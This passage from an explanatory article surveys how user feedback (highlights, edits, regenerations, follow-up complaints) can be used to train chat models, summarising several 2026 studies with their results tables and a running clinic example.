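If users can highlight part of a response, developers also learn where the problem is. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, give some idea of how much that could help. A model trained on criticism of individual steps in its reasoning scored 16.11 percentage points higher than one trained only with a right-or-wrong reward, though part of that gap may come from differences between the two training methods. It scored 5.27 points higher than a model trained in the same way on complete correct solutions. The critic was another model, which could find the faulty step more reliably than most users could.

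Users have to read closely to highlight problems, and they can't highlight omissions, such as a missing warning. Like a thumbs-down, a highlight marks where the user noticed a problem, which may not be where the problem began.

### Edits and second attempts

Suppose the clinic's nurses use the assistant to draft letters, which they correct before sending. Their corrections are useful feedback and take no extra time, because the nurses have to fix the letters anyway. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that each edit can be used in three ways. The corrected letter is an example to imitate, the draft and the correction form a preference pair, and the size of the change measures how bad the draft was.

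Each can mislead. A nurse may correct the dose but leave a clumsy paragraph alone, so the final letter is better than the draft but still a poor model to copy. Changing "every four hours" to "every six hours" alters one word and could prevent an overdose, while making the greeting friendlier might alter twenty. Misra and colleagues give an unedited draft the best possible score, but a hurried nurse may have sent a mediocre letter or fixed it in another program. One person interviewed by Sharma and colleagues said, "I accept a sub-optimal reply and fix it manually".

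In Misra and colleagues' experiments on two tasks, combining the three signals worked better than using any one alone. The users were simulated, so the experiments did not test how often real people leave errors uncorrected.

Some chat products have a button that generates another response to the same prompt. The user only has to click and wait briefly, and the developers get two responses to compare. But the click doesn't show which response the user preferred, or whether the user disliked the first or was just curious. Asking the user to choose would show the preference, but the user would have to read both responses. People also retry by typing the request again. Half of the 16 people Sharma and colleagues interviewed described doing this, one of them "out of sheer laziness".

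### What users write next

Users often react to a response in their next message without being asked. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and classed the user's second message as feedback in 30 of them, using a broad definition that included rewording a request or asking for clarification. Sharma and colleagues cite an earlier dataset, for which an automated search found feedback in fewer than 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on what researchers count as feedback and how they look for it.

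Users can praise a model for a bad response. When Liu and colleagues read some of the examples, they found users praising a model for answering requests it should have refused. Complaints may apply to only one person. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A language model used as a filter in that study classified only 47.9% of complaints as helpful to other people who asked the same question.

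Politeness can also make feedback misleading. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small models attempt tasks by day and fine-tuned them each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one experiment, the judge was a separate model that read simulated customers' reactions. The customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they could not tell whether the agent had done what it said. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Treating thanks for the clinic's false booking confirmation as approval would likewise train a model on a failure.

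In Kongsilp's shopping experiments, the simulated users knew whether the agent had bought the right thing. One version of the judge still treated polite remarks as approval when users had given up, and three of the five models trained on its judgments collapsed. Another version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of the five models trained with it stayed close to those trained on the true outcomes for two weeks, but then slowly got worse because clear verdicts were scarce.

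### A dispute over follow-up messages

Liu and colleagues and Don-Yehiya and colleagues reach different conclusions about whether complaints in users' messages can improve a model. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write two new responses to each request that had drawn a complaint, one based on the request alone and the other on both the request and the complaint. On the LMSYS conversations, a reward model preferred the response based on both only 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19% when it was not.

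They also fine-tuned Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B on the new responses. A GPT-4 judge scored the trained models:

| Conversations and model | MT-Bench: request only | MT-Bench: with complaint | WildBench: request only | WildBench: with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
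| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved three of the four MT-Bench scores and lowered all four WildBench scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess what users left unstated may follow those requests less closely.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues began with errors they had planted themselves. They took a strong model's responses to 500 difficult prompts and had another model damage each response in four ways. In one example, a command to delete inactive user accounts became a command to delete every account. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then tried to improve the responses, with and without simulated feedback that explained how to fix the error. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints. A language model checked whether each revision had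 dealt with the problem:

| Responses | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Small | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Small | 26% | 53% |

A second LLM judge compared the two revisions without being told what the problem was. For the real complaints, it more often preferred the version written without feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem. For the large model, the judge chose the corrected version in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34.0% of those with real complaints. The judge tended to favour improvements in style.

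They also tested a bare statement that the response was wrong, which is the closest thing in these studies to a thumbs-down. It raised the fix rate by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one, roughly a third of the benefit of a full explanation. Every response in that test was wrong, whereas people sometimes give a thumbs-down to responses that aren't.

The results with real complaints are less certain. When people checked the verdicts on whether a problem had been fixed, agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. The measure also favours the version written with feedback, because it is based on whether the revision did what the user wanted, and only that version's writer had seen what the user wanted. A revision can do well on this measure and still be worse than the original response, if the change the user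 asked for was a bad one.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, automatic comparisons often failed to favour the version written with feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give good reason to distrust such comparisons, which makes the 48% and 19% in the earlier study weaker evidence. Their argument does less to explain the lower WildBench scores, which came from new questions where the judge had no correction to overlook. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training but did not train a model. A complaint can help a model fix one response even if training on that complaint doesn't improve its answers to other people's questions.

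A third study did find gains from training. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used 14,000 real conversations. Their method shows the model a user's next message and measures how that changes the probability of each token in the original response:

$$A_i = \ln\frac{P(\text{token } i \text{ after seeing the message})}{P(\text{token } i \text{ before seeing it})}$$

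Training makes tokens with a positive *A* more likely and tokens with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains. If the probability of continuing after "yes" falls from 80% to 10% when the model is given the complaint, *A* is ln(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1. In effect, the method locates the faulty passage, so the user doesn't have to mark it.

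Most of the gains were small. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a general test of responses, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on an instruction-following test. Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard prompts. Training with follow-up messages can therefore improve a model, but the benefit depends on the method and on what the team tests.

### Making useful feedback easier to give

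Sharma and colleagues asked why people give chatbots such poor feedback when they often give one another good feedback. From their 16 interviews they identified four barriers:

- **Common ground:** the chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user starts again or gives up.
- **Verifiability:** the user can't easily check the response or see whether the chatbot acted on a correction.
- **Communication:** the user knows something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the chatbot doesn't ask.
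- **Informativeness:** the user types something like "try again", which gives the chatbot too little to work with.

Some of the five people with little experience of chatbots for complex tasks had not known that they could give feedback at all.

The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface with seven additions. Users could highlight and comment on passages, undo a step, reuse common instructions and compare two versions side by side. They could also ask for help in wording their feedback, have a message checked before sending it, and ask the model to explain how it had interpreted them. Twenty people spent at least 20 minutes on a writing task with FeedbackGPT and the same on another with ChatGPT. The researchers coded each piece of feedback they gave:

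| Average per person | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32.5% | 58.4% |
| Feedback specific enough to act on | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Clearly worded feedback | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| Characters per message | 242 | 585 |

The increase in clear wording could easily be chance (*p* = 0.46), but the other three are unlikely to be. Some of the extra length may come from the highlighted passages and ready-made instructions that the software could add to a message.

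Better feedback did not make participants noticeably more satisfied with the finished text (3.91 out of 5 with FeedbackGPT and 3.87 with ChatGPT), and they rated their productivity about the same (3.65 and 3.63). Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them. The participants were volunteers who had agreed to finish a task, so the study does not show how many ordinary users would make the effort. At the clinic, a nurse who drafts letters every day might well use highlights and comments, but the parent of a crying child probably would not.
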